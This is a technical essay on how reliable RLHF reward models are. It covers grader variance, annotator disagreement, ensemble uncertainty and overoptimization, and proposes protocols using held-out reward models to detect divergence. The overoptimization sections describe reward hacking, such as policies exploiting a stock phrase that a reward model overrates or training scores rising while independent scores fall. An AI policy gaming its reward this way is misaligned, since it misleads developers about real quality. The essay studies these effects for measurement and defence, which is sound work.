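In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five language models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench and then grade all the answers from 1 to 10. With one answer per question and a single judge, differences between judges accounted for more than 94% of the variance in a model's average score, because averaging over 80 questions removed most of the other noise but not the judge's own tendencies. The judges also differed in which models they favored. Qwen gave its own answers and Gemini's the same average of 8.02, while Claude gave Qwen 5.99 and Gemini 8.68. Three of the five models could rank first, depending on the judge. Likewise, scoring more answers with one reward model measures that model more precisely but does not reduce the effect of its seed.

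*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) examined 120 pieces of writing by 30 students of Chinese. Two human examiners and seven AI systems graded each piece. The human scores were more reliable overall, and combining human and AI scores improved reliability. The analysis treats the AI systems as a random sample of possible raters, but four of the seven came from OpenAI and two from Google. Related systems may make similar mistakes, in which case the estimates would overstate how reliable a more varied sample of AI raters would be. A study of reward models would have the same weakness if its base models came from only one or two companies.

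### Shared errors count as repeatable

The repeatable part T(i) is whatever the models have in common on a pair of answers, including any shared error. In the T5 experiment, all reward models for a task learned from the same preference pairs, and all base models had the same architecture and learned from the same collection of web text, so T(i) includes the effects of these choices.

A shared error can even raise the measured reliability. Kishore simulated ratings in which the language models rewarded longer responses more than the human raters did. This bias increased the differences between responses, which the analysis counted as signal. The variance component for responses was 1.089 for the language models and 0.871 for the human raters. The alpha values and generalizability coefficients did not reveal the bias, which became visible only when Kishore compared the gap between model and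 human scores with response length. Zhu and colleagues state the same limitation for their panel of judges, whose average retains any bias that all the judges share.

The published accuracies can be used to estimate roughly how much of the T5 reward models' error would persist if they were retrained. The 770-million-parameter models matched the human label on 69.3% of the held-out summary pairs. If the normal model also holds for the labels, this corresponds to a correlation of 0.57 between the reward model's margin and the preference behind the label. Correcting this correlation for noise, as in classical test theory, means dividing it by the square root of the reliability, √0.77 = 0.88. The result is 0.65, which converts back to an accuracy of about 72.5%. This is the expected accuracy of the average of an unlimited number of pretraining runs.

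Averaging away all the seed noise would therefore raise agreement with the labels by only about 3 percentage points. Some of the remaining mismatch is noise in the labels, but label noise can't explain all of it, because a larger T5 reward model matched 79.5% of the same labels. On at least 7% of the pairs, the larger model prefers the right summary and the average of the smaller models would still prefer the wrong one. The estimate is rough because the reliability of 0.77 comes from summaries that a policy wrote, not from the labelled pairs.

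## Finding out why models disagree on particular comparisons

A developer who wants to reduce disagreement needs to know which comparisons cause it, but variance components only describe the average comparison in a test set. Two reward models may prefer different answers because the answers are about equally good, some training labels are wrong, people want different things, few training pairs resemble the comparison, or the training runs differed by chance. More seeds, more data and more annotators each address only some of these causes.

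To study a single comparison, a researcher can train several reward models and record each one's margin for the pair. The mean margin μ shows which answer the models favor overall, and the standard deviation σ shows how much they differ. If margins from new training runs follow a normal distribution, the chance that the next run would reverse the average choice is

Φ(−|μ| / σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The chance is 31% when the mean is half a standard deviation from zero, 16% when it is one standard deviation away, and 2% when it is two.

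### Ten models trained on the same Anthropic data

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same preference pairs, each in a different random order. The pairs came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, a public collection of choices between chatbot replies. For each pair, the researchers subtracted the rejected reply's score from the preferred reply's score and averaged this margin across the ten models. The mean margin was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, so on average the models scored the rejected reply higher even though they had trained on the labels for those pairs.

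Wang and colleagues then sorted a validation set by mean margin and had GPT-4 label it again. GPT-4 matched the original labels on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest mean margins, 54.4% of those with margins near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. In the lowest group, GPT-4 agreed with the reward models rather than the human label about five times out of six. Many of these labels are probably mistakes, but GPT-4 and the reward models may also share preferences that some annotators don't have.

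Three of their examples show why the mean and the standard deviation have to be read together:

| Prompt | Mean margin | Standard deviation | Mean / SD (absolute) | Chance that a new run reverses the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to study for a test efficiently | −5.86 | 0.75 | 7.8 | Practically zero |
| Help with an outdoor running routine | 0.0027 | 0.22 | 0.01 | About 50% |
| A singer's home address | 9.16 | 0.99 | 9.3 | Practically zero |

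The models' margins varied least on the running question, where both replies ask what kind of running or program the user wants. Yet it is the only one of the three comparisons on which retrained models would often choose different replies. On the other two, the margins vary more, but the models choose the same reply. They prefer the refusal to reveal the singer's address, as the annotator did, and for advice on studying they prefer the reply the annotator rejected.

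When Wang and colleagues divided the training pairs into 20 groups by mean margin, the standard deviation of the margin was flat across the middle groups and higher at both ends. They suggest that models differ in how closely they fit labels that contradict the rest of the data, and that pairs with very large margins may contain simple patterns that lead models to learn non-robust features.

Differences in scale could also produce a U shape. Suppose ten models differ only in the factor by which they multiply their margins, and these factors have a standard deviation of 10%. The margins would then have a standard deviation of 0.92 for the singer's address, 0.59 for the study question and almost nothing for the running question. The first two are not far from the observed 0.99 and 0.75, so much of the spread at the ends may never affect a choice. Dividing each model's margins by their overall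 standard deviation would show how much of the U shape remains.

Wang and colleagues also split the training data into tenths by mean margin and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Flipping the labels in the lowest two tenths improved the results. But these were the pairs whose labels contradicted what the ten models had learned, so training on them would teach the opposite. The result would look much the same whether the labels were mistakes or expressed a consistent minority taste.

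### Five causes and what would reduce them

| Cause | Typical signs | Averaging more seeds | More preference pairs | More annotators per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | Margins close to zero in every model; annotators report a tie or a slight preference | Makes the choice repeatable, but it hardly matters | Little effect | Confirms the tie |
| Wrong labels | Fresh votes contradict the original label | No effect | Helps if the new labels are better | Corrects random mistakes |
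| Real differences between people | Annotators firmly prefer different answers; the models may agree with each other | No effect | No effect on the split itself | Measures the split but does not remove it |
| Thin data | Models trained on different samples of pairs diverge | Helps partly | Helps if the new pairs resemble this one | Little effect |
| Training noise | Models trained on identical pairs diverge | Reduces it | Usually helps | Little effect |

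Averaging more seeds only makes the combined score more repeatable. It doesn't make two single reward models agree any better.

A useful calculation separates disagreement between models from uncertainty that all the models express. Let p be the probability that a reward model gives to the first answer, computed from its margin. The variance of a yes-or-no choice with probability p is p(1 − p). For several models whose average probability is p̄,

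p̄(1 − p̄) = variance of p between models + average of p(1 − p).

Statisticians call the first term on the right epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and can shrink with more data. They call the second term aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the choices themselves. If ten models all give the first answer a probability of 50%, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.25. If five models give it 90% and five give it 10%, the average is still 50%, but the first term is 0.16 and the second is 0.09. More preference pairs might settle the comparison when the models are split like this, but not when they all give 50%.

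Sparse preference data and training noise both contribute to the epistemic term. They are hard to separate because the seed matters most where the preference pairs don't determine the score. The best test is to train one group of models with different seeds on the same pairs, and another group with different seeds on resampled pairs. If the margins on a comparison vary much more in the second group, the choice of training pairs affects that comparison. The researcher can then add similar pairs to the training data and check whether the margins vary less.

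### Mistakes and real differences between people

Annotators often disagree, and how often depends heavily on the comparison. Wang and colleagues cite an agreement rate of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recount that the researchers on the summarization project of Stiennon and colleagues agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, between two summaries from one policy, and about 80% of the easiest, between a model's summary and a human one. After discussing the comparisons, they agreed on about 95%. Much of the original disagreement therefore probably came from oversights, although some researchers may have given in to their colleagues.

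For requests to chatbots, taste seems to matter more. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets, MultiPref, with four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. Annotators preferred different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding cases where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. Three of the researchers examined 50 of these disagreements from each dataset and recorded possible reasons. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, an ambiguous request in 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%. The researchers attribute more than 75% of disagreements to ambiguous requests or to individual preferences about matters such as length and complexity.

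The frequency of split votes is weak evidence that annotators have different tastes. If each of four annotators independently misjudged 12% of pairs, about 40% of pairs would have a split vote even if their tastes were identical. The evidence for taste comes from reading the examples, but two answers can differ in length without that being why annotators disagreed. The most convincing cases are the 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs in which some annotators strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other.

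Reward models are poor at detecting such divisions. Zhang and colleagues treated a small margin as the sign of a divisive pair and measured detection with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen divisive pair ranks above a randomly chosen pair of another kind. Guessing gives 0.5. Standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, even when trained on every annotator's vote and not just the majority's. Models that predict a distribution of ratings for each answer did better, scoring between 0.55 and 0.65, but were still far from reliable.

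This experiment used the margins of single models, but comparing retrained models would probably not reveal the divisions among annotators either. If 70% of annotators prefer short answers, every retrained model can learn to favor them, so low disagreement between reward models isn't evidence that people agree.

Even an accurate margin doesn't show whether people find two answers nearly equal or strongly disagree about which is better. A margin of 0.4 means that about 60% of people should choose the first answer. This could be because everyone finds that answer slightly better but often picks the other, or because 60% of people strongly prefer the first answer and 40% strongly prefer the second. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit for models that predict both an average score and a spread for each answer. Preference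 pairs alone cannot determine how large the spreads are, because multiplying all the averages and spreads by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. The paper also proves that two extra labels per answer, stating whether it exceeds a low and a high standard of quality, are enough to determine both the averages and the spreads.

Developers can also train an ensemble to represent differences between people. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fits eight reward models together so that the share of models preferring an answer matches the share of annotators who did. Disagreement among these models estimates how divided people are, unlike disagreement between retrained copies of one model, which estimates training noise.

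More annotators will not produce a consensus where people have firm reasons to differ. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of safety testing for mental health, attributes the disagreement among its expert raters to different frameworks and norms. More votes can still help measure how divided people are, but most datasets contain too few. When people are evenly split, the vote share has a standard error of 25 percentage points with four annotators and 10 points with 25 annotators.

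Some votes don't express a stable preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot based on how the question is asked. Removing highly inconsistent annotators from their data reversed the majority judgment about harm for 18.6% of prompts. Removing any group of annotators would change some close majorities, but Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the inconsistency was biased in a particular direction, so adding more annotators of the same kind would not average it out.

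Wrong labels are easier to deal with. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates how each training pair affected a reward model's performance on other comparisons. Annotators who could not see the original labels then checked pairs from Anthropic's data. In a search for labels that favored long answers, they judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious pairs mislabeled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. In a search for labels that favored sycophancy, the numbers were 55 and 33. Without the random samples for comparison, the sycophancy result would look much stronger than it is.

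Deleting every pair that divides annotators can change what a reward model measures. Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models with 13 billion parameters, each on a different set of 2,000 summary comparisons. One set had the highest annotator agreement, one had the lowest, one covered a range of agreement levels, and one was random. On a random test set, the model trained on low-agreement pairs was clearly the least accurate, and the model trained on the range was the most accurate. The high-agreement model matched expert ratings of whether a summary fit the facts of the source better than the range model did (a Kendall correlation of 0.75 against 0.35). The range model better matched expert ratings of whether a summary selected the important content (0.74 against 0.51). With only one model per set, seed noise could explain some of these differences.

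### How well disagreement predicts error

There is only weak evidence that the models disagree mainly where they are wrong. If they did, a developer could send only the high-disagreement pairs to annotators.

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) fine-tuned ensembles of reward models. The models in each ensemble started from the same pretrained model but had different random scoring layers and different samples of the training pairs. Gleave and Irving used the ensembles to choose which summary comparisons to label. With a budget of 4,096 labels, choosing the comparisons with the highest variance across the ensemble worked no better than choosing at random.

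To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human data and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from these probabilities to measure the exact error on every pair. The rank correlation between an ensemble's variance and its error was at most 0.36, which explains about 13% of the variation in error. The correlation rose from 0.25 with 3 models to 0.36 with 42. They suspect that the models were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model.

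The correlation could be as low as 0.36 even if the ensemble estimated the variance of its error well, because chance makes some errors small where the variance is large. Suppose that errors are normally distributed and that about two thirds of pairs have a variance between 0.37 and 2.7 times the typical one. Even a perfect estimate of the variance would then have a correlation of only about 0.4 with the squared error (on a logarithmic scale). Variance may therefore describe groups of pairs fairly well while being a poor guide to any single pair.

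*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) reports such a pattern in five models trained on separate parts of a dataset. These models compare two answers directly instead of scoring each one. A language model supplied the labels that counted as correct. The ensemble was 92.0% accurate on the tenth of held-out comparisons with the lowest variance between models and 59.4% accurate on the tenth with the highest. Using variance to identify errors gave an AUROC of 0.670.

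This result is less encouraging relative to the earlier one than it first appears, because with an overall error rate of 24.3%, an AUROC of 0.670 corresponds to a rank correlation of only about 0.25 between variance and being wrong. A developer who checked only the tenth of comparisons with the highest variance would find about one sixth of all the errors. The models were also wrong on 8% of the comparisons in the lowest-variance tenth.

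Part of the relationship between variance and errors probably reflects near-ties, because Formenti and colleagues measured the variance of probabilities rather than of margins. Raising a margin from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points to the probability, but raising it from 5 to 6 adds only 0.4 points. The same disagreement about margins therefore produces much more variance on close comparisons, where errors are also more common. Any test of ensemble variance should check whether it predicts errors better than the size of the average margin does.

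Formenti and colleagues checked how many errors occurred where the labeling model clearly preferred one answer. They queried the labeling model 11 times about each of 1,600 new comparisons between answers from untrained policies. In 4.4% of these comparisons, the ensemble had high variance and contradicted the labeling model's majority choice. This group included 2.6% of all comparisons in which the labeling model chose the same answer more than 80% of the time. The labeling model therefore had a clear preference in about 60% of the high-variance errors.

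Changing how uncertainty is estimated does not reliably solve the problem. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares ensembles of small scoring networks, ensembles of LoRA adapters, random dropout of parts of the network, and a statistical approximation for a single scoring layer, and finds that none was consistently best across datasets and model sizes. The choice of base model mattered more, and methods that kept it frozen did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. Larger models were confidently correct more often, but their confident errors did not fall at the same rate. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) likewise reports that ensembles and dropout generally beat random selection at finding reliable scores, but not consistently across datasets.

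### A procedure for high-disagreement pairs

The following procedure combines these findings. No study has tested it as a whole, and its cut-offs are a matter of judgment. Developers who penalize uncertain scores during training can use it to find out what they are penalizing.

1. **Rank the pairs by reversals.** If a share q of the models prefers the first answer, two randomly chosen models disagree with a probability of about 2q(1 − q). Rank the pairs by this number, and draw an equally large random sample of other pairs for comparison.

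2. **Set aside the near-ties.** If every model gives both answers a probability between 40% and 60%, the models agree that the choice is close. Ask annotators about a sample of these pairs and let them answer "no difference". If most do, either answer will serve. If they firmly prefer one answer, the models have missed something, and the pair should stay in the procedure. If they firmly prefer different answers, treat the pair as a division between people.

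3. **Collect fresh votes on the rest.** Shuffle the two answers, hide the original label, and ask at least five people which answer they prefer, how strongly and why. An evenly divided population would give five identical votes only about 6% of the time. Ask some people the same question again on another day, because a person who changes sides probably has no firm preference.

4. **Act on the votes.** If nearly everyone contradicts the original label, correct it and look for similar mistakes elsewhere in the data. If people hold firm and opposite views, collect more votes to measure the split, keep the vote shares, and decide openly whose preferences the reward model should follow. More seeds cannot make that decision. If nearly everyone prefers the same answer but the models still disagree, the problem lies in the models or in the range of their training data.

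5. **Separate thin data from training noise.** Compare models trained with different seeds on the same pairs with models trained on resampled pairs. If resampling adds a lot of variation, collect more pairs of this kind. If it adds little, average more seeds, preferably with separately pretrained base models.

6. **Reword the answers.** *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) shows that a single reward model can reverse its choice when GPT-4o replaces a few words without changing the meaning. The researchers kept rewording the answers until the choice changed, so their examples do not show how often this happens with ordinary paraphrases. If a few ordinary paraphrases reverse the choice, add reworded versions of the pair to the training data, since averaging more seeds may preserve a sensitivity that all the models share.

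7. **Check the random sample in the same way.** Send its pairs to the same annotators without telling them which group a pair came from. If the models contradict a clear majority about as often there as among the high-disagreement pairs, disagreement is a poor way to choose what to check, and a random sample would serve just as well.

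## Measuring agreement under optimization

Two reward models can agree on most held-out preference pairs and still disagree about the answers that optimization produces. Held-out pairs mostly contain ordinary answers, whereas best-of-n and reinforcement learning favor answers with unusually high scores, including scores that are high because of the reward model's errors.

### Why held-out agreement is too optimistic

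If the repeatable part of a score and the training noise are independent and normally distributed, and the average score is 0, the expected repeatable part of an answer's score is the score times the reliability. With the reliability of 0.77 estimated for the 770-million-parameter summary models, an answer that scores 3 should get about 2.3 from a retrained model. A larger n raises the winning score, and the expected error grows in proportion. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* calls this regressional Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. This effect alone never makes further optimization harmful, because the repeatable part keeps rising with the score.

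Rare errors do more damage under optimization and are harder to detect in held-out pairs. Suppose two reward models' scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If 1% of answers contain a stock phrase that adds 5 points to the first model's score and nothing to the second's, agreement on random pairs falls only from 85.6% to 84.9%. But when the first model is used to select the best of 64 answers, 47% of prompts have at least one answer with the phrase, and such an answer is almost always selected. The improvement in the second model's score is then only about a third of the improvement in the first's.

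Real scores can behave similarly. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyzes best-of-n by comparing the highest-scoring correct answers with the highest-scoring incorrect ones. Even if scores in both groups are normally distributed, drawing more samples can make the result worse when the scores of incorrect answers vary widely.

Reinforcement learning adds another problem, because it moves the policy toward answers unlike those in the preference pairs. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* calls this extremal Goodhart and attributes the eventual fall in real quality in its experiments mainly to it. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) found the same weakness in small simulated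 environments. The data barely constrained rewards outside the training distribution, and neural networks produced spuriously high rewards there.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that, after the first policy update, the usual training loss no longer gives a consistent estimate of the reward model's weights for the current policy. Standard training may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited preference pairs of the same kind. The paper's remedy is to retrain the reward model on the same pairs, giving more weight to answers that the current policy is likely to produce.

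Reward models are also less accurate when comparing good answers. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that accuracy fell when they kept only pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, and fell further as they raised the threshold. They suggest this is because good answers are harder to tell apart, are rare in the training data, and have similar scores. In most pairs sampled from an optimized policy, both answers score highly.

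### Transferred gain

A direct way to measure agreement under optimization is to let one reward model choose an answer and ask another how much better the choice is than a random answer. Suppose model 1 chooses the best of n answers. The transferred gain is

One measure of agreement under optimization is the difference between model 2's average scores for chosen and random answers, divided by the same difference for model 1.

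A value of 1 means the whole improvement appears in model 2's scores, and 0 means none of it does. A negative value means model 2 scores the chosen answers lower than random ones. The subtraction removes each model's free constant, provided the chosen and random answers are for the same prompts.

Under a simple model, the transferred gain equals the correlation between the two models' scores. Let U₁ and U₂ be the scores that the models give an answer, each measured from that model's average for the prompt. Assume that they are jointly normal with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation r. Among answers with U₁ = u, the average of U₂ is then

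r × (s₂/s₁) × u.

Model 1's choice depends only on U₁, so the same relation holds for the answers it chooses. Averaging over many sets of n answers gives

average U₂ of chosen answers = r × (s₂/s₁) × average U₁ of chosen answers.

The transferred gain is therefore r × s₂/s₁, or r when the two models have equal variance. *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) states the general form of this result and credits it to David and Galambos. The same ratio holds for an idealized form of reinforcement learning that multiplies each answer's probability under the starting policy by exp(U₁/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. This raises the average of U₁ by s₁²/β and the average of U₂ by r × s₁ × s₂/β.

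The formula doesn't include the number of answers, n, so under the normal model the transferred gain is the same share at every n. The difference in points between the two models' gains still grows with n. If the transferred gain falls as n rises, that suggests the models disagree more about the highest-scoring answers than about ordinary ones. In the example with the stock phrase, it falls from 83% at n = 2 to 33% at n = 64.

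Animal breeders use the same arithmetic in the breeder's equation, which predicts that the offspring of selected parents keep only the heritable share of the parents' advantage. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies the equation to language models that rewrite their own instructions, where a program keeps the rewrite that does best on a small test. With a 16-item test, the winner's advantage over the other rewrites on held-out items was only 1% to 51% of its advantage on the test. A formula that assumes normally distributed effects predicted this share with an average error of 0.064, compared with 0.034 for a calculation that used the actual distribution. The formula overestimated the share when some rewrites were far worse than the rest, so researchers should measure the gain that transfers at the n they plan to use instead of inferring it from a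 correlation.

### Choosing among up to 64 summaries

Eisenstein and colleagues used each of their 25 T5 reward models to choose among summaries of Reddit posts, and published the average scores that the other models gave the summaries it chose. The transferred gains here are calculated from those averages.

At 770 million parameters, a random summary scored 0.785. With n = 64, the chosen summary scored 2.907 under the reward model used to choose it, 2.744 under models from the same pretraining run, and 2.348 under models from other runs. These are gains of 2.122, 1.959 and 1.563 over the random summary, so 92% of the gain transfers to models from the same pretraining run and 74% to models from other runs.

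| n | Gain according to the selecting model | Transferred, same run | Transferred, different runs | Same top choice, same run | Same top choice, different runs | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 93% | 76% | 89% | 78% | 50% |
| 4 | 1.02 | 93% | 76% | 79% | 62% | 25% |
| 8 | 1.38 | 93% | 76% | 72% | 50% | 13% |
| 16 | 1.67 | 93% | 75% | 65% | 39% | 6% |
| 32 | 1.91 | 92% | 74% | 59% | 32% | 3% |
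| 64 | 2.12 | 92% | 74% | 55% | 26% | 2% |

The transferred gains at n = 2 are close to the correlations estimated earlier from the models' agreement on choices. They hardly fall as n grows, so there is no sign of a common error like the stock phrase. But models from other runs score the chosen summary 0.14 points lower than the selecting model does at n = 2, and 0.56 points lower, four times as much, at n = 64.

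Gains from the last increases in n transfer less between runs than gains from the first. Going from 32 to 64 summaries adds 0.210 points under the selecting model but only 0.145 points, or 69% as much, under models from other runs. The overall percentage transferred changes slowly because it includes all the earlier gains. The other five combinations of task and model size look similar, with 76% to 81% of the gain transferring between runs at the largest n, at most about 3 percentage points less than at n = 2.

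The models appear to agree much less when measured by top-1 agreement. At n = 64, two models from the same pretraining run choose the same summary 54.6% of the time, and two from different runs do so 26.0% of the time, compared with 1.6% by chance. Most of the gain still transfers because the models usually disagree about which of several good summaries is best. If scores are normally distributed, a model from another run scores the chosen summary, on average, about 1.7 standard deviations above its own mean. That average is higher than its scores for about 96% of random summaries. Transferred gain is therefore a better measure than top-1 agreement for a developer who cares about average quality.

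The scores are not exactly normally distributed. If they were, the gain of 0.58 at n = 2 would imply a gain of 2.42 at n = 64, but the actual gain is 2.12. Very high scores may be rarer than in a normal distribution, or the policy may have generated some summaries more than once. The transferred gain still stays nearly constant, because that only requires the second model's expected score to rise in proportion to the first model's.

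These results cover only moderate selection from a policy that nobody had optimized against a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* covers selection up to n = 60,000, and a transferred gain measured at n = 64 is weak evidence about selection at that scale.

### Falling agreement during reinforcement learning

Eisenstein and colleagues also measured agreement while they trained a summarization policy. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five summaries for each validation prompt, had the reward models rank them, and averaged the Spearman correlation over pairs of models. The correlation fell during training. It fell more when the penalty for drifting from the starting policy was weak, and it was substantially lower for reward models from different pretraining runs.

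The correlation between reward models can fall even if their errors haven't grown, because training makes a policy's answers more alike and leaves less real variation for the models to agree about. Suppose 77% of the variance in scores is repeatable and 23% is noise. If training halves the repeatable variance and leaves the noise unchanged, the correlation drops from 0.77 to 0.63. To distinguish larger errors from reduced variation, researchers can also report the standard deviation of the difference between the models' centred scores, which grows only if the models diverge.

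The average score of the policy's answers is more informative. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger T5 reward model, trained on the same preference pairs, to score policies that they had trained against single smaller models:

| Penalty strength β | Trained against 220 million parameters | Against 770 million | Against 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.40 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | 1.51 | 1.59 |
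| 0.01 | −1.78 | 1.43 | 1.73 |

Weakening the penalty from 0.1 to 0.03 helped the policies trained against reward models of the two larger sizes. Weakening it further to 0.01 slightly hurt the policy trained against the 770-million-parameter reward model and ruined the one trained against the 220-million-parameter model.

The smallest reward models also agreed most with each other before the policy was optimized. When choosing between two summaries, 220-million-parameter models from different pretraining runs agreed 81% of the time, compared with 78% for each of the larger sizes. High agreement on the starting policy's answers therefore did not predict which reward models would withstand optimization. The smallest models were less accurate, and they may have agreed partly because they relied on the same crude features.

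Bai and colleagues' experiment with split preference data, mentioned earlier, is the clearest example of using a held-out reward model to monitor training. It covered seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, every policy trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model, and in the other against a reward model of its own size. In every run, the held-out models agreed closely with the training models at first but later gave lower scores than the training models did. Larger reward models were more robust, and policies trained against small ones eventually did poorly according to the largest held-out model. Bai and colleagues caution that reward models trained on the two halves of the data may share failures, which this comparison cannot reveal.

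Recent experiments with other kinds of automated graders show how quickly a policy's independent score can start to fall while its training score keeps rising. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy was trained against a grader that reasons before it scores. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from that grader rose from 1808 to 1972, while its rating from a separate reference grader fell from 803 to 502. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a policy on medical questions against written grading criteria. The independent score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training score kept rising to 72%. A developer who compared only the first and last checkpoints could have missed both peaks.

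### A limit on how fast errors can grow

Afrin and Shihab prove a bound on how much best-of-n can overstate quality. Suppose that a developer averages the scores of several reward models and keeps the best of K answers. Define the error of an answer as its average score minus its true quality, after removing any constant for the prompt. If high and low errors are no more common than in a normal distribution with variance v, the expected overstatement of the chosen answer is at most

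√(2v log K),

where log is the natural logarithm.

The proof starts from the fact that the chosen answer's error cannot exceed the largest error among the K answers. For any positive number λ, exp(λ × largest error) is at most the sum of exp(λ × error) over all K answers. The assumption about the errors limits the average of each term to exp(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms gives

average largest error ≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2.

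The right side is smallest when λ = √(2 log K / v), which gives the bound.

For example, if four reward models have errors with a variance of 1 and a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the error of their average has a variance of 1/4 + 3/4 × 0.5 = 0.625. With K = 32, the bound is √(2 × 0.625 × 3.47) = 2.08, compared with 2.63 for a single model. The bound grows slowly with further search, reaching 2.94 at K = 1,024.

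The actual overstatement is usually much smaller. If quality and errors are both normal and quality has a variance of 1, the expected overstatement in this example is 1.01, about half the bound. One reason is that the winning answer often has high quality and not just a large error, and another is that √(2 log K) is itself an upper limit. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that the expected maximum of K standard normal values approaches √(2 log K) only as K grows. For K = 32, the expected maximum is 2.07 and √(2 log K) is 2.63.

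Afrin and Shihab also tested four real reward models from three model families with K = 32. The average overstatement was 0.80 for one policy and 0.69 for another, compared with bounds of 2.75 and 2.98 calculated from the estimated error variances. The test used a fifth reward model as a stand-in for true quality, so it could not detect errors that all five models share.

The assumption about rare errors can require a v much larger than the measured variance. In the earlier example, a stock phrase adds 5 points to 1% of answers. The variance of this error is only 0.25, but v must be about 2.7 to satisfy the assumption. A researcher who uses the measured variance as v may therefore get a number that isn't a valid bound. The true v also includes any error that all the reward models share, which cannot be detected from their scores alone.

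The bound suits best-of-n better than reinforcement learning. Afrin and Shihab extend it to searches in which earlier scores influence later answers, but only if, given everything that came before, the errors still average zero and stay within the same limits. Training can break this condition by moving the policy toward answers that the reward models overrate.

### A protocol for testing agreement

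No study has validated a complete protocol, so the following one combines parts of published experiments with some judgment about the numbers.

The developer should hold back at least two reward models from optimization, each trained on the same preference pairs as the selecting model. One should differ from the selecting model only in its fine-tuning seed, and the other should also have a different pretraining seed or base model. If much more of the gain transfers to the first than to the second, the selecting model's high scores depend heavily on its base model. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) uses one reward model to guide a policy and another to evaluate it, but the two learned from different preference datasets, so a low transferred gain between them could reflect different preferences and not just training noise.

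The held-out reward models must not be used to train the policy, set the penalty or choose the checkpoint. If one is used to pick the best of ten checkpoints, that selection inflates its score for the chosen checkpoint. The final estimate then needs a reward model that was not used to make the choice.

For best-of-n, the developer should sample a large pool of answers to prompts that neither the reward models nor the policy trained on, and have every reward model score the whole pool. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used 128 prompts with 8,192 answers each. One pool provides estimates for every smaller n, without drawing random subsets. Sort the N answers to a prompt from lowest to highest by the selecting model's score. The answer in position i is the best of a random subset of n with probability

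C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, because the other n − 1 answers must all come from lower positions. Weighting the second model's scores by these probabilities gives its expected score for the chosen answer. With four answers and n = 2, the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The pool should be several times larger than the largest n, since at n = N the estimate depends on a single answer per prompt.

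Each reward model can be used in turn to select responses, with no extra scoring. Doing this also corrects for unequal scales. If selecting with model 1 raises model 2's score by r × s₂/s₁ times the gain in model 1's score, and selecting with model 2 raises model 1's score by r × s₁/s₂ times the gain in model 2's score, the scales s₁ and s₂ cancel when the two ratios are multiplied, and the square root of the product is r.

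For reinforcement learning, the developer should use the same prompts at every checkpoint, including the starting policy, and sample perhaps eight answers to each. For each prompt, the developer should subtract each reward model's average score on the starting policy's answers from that model's scores, then divide by its standard deviation on those answers. The average and standard deviation must stay fixed throughout training, because centring each checkpoint separately would erase the gain in score.

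About eight checkpoints, spaced evenly by the selecting model's score, should be enough to see a change of direction. Besides the total transferred gain, it is worth calculating the transfer between neighboring checkpoints:

(change in the held-out model's average score) / (change in the selecting model's average score).

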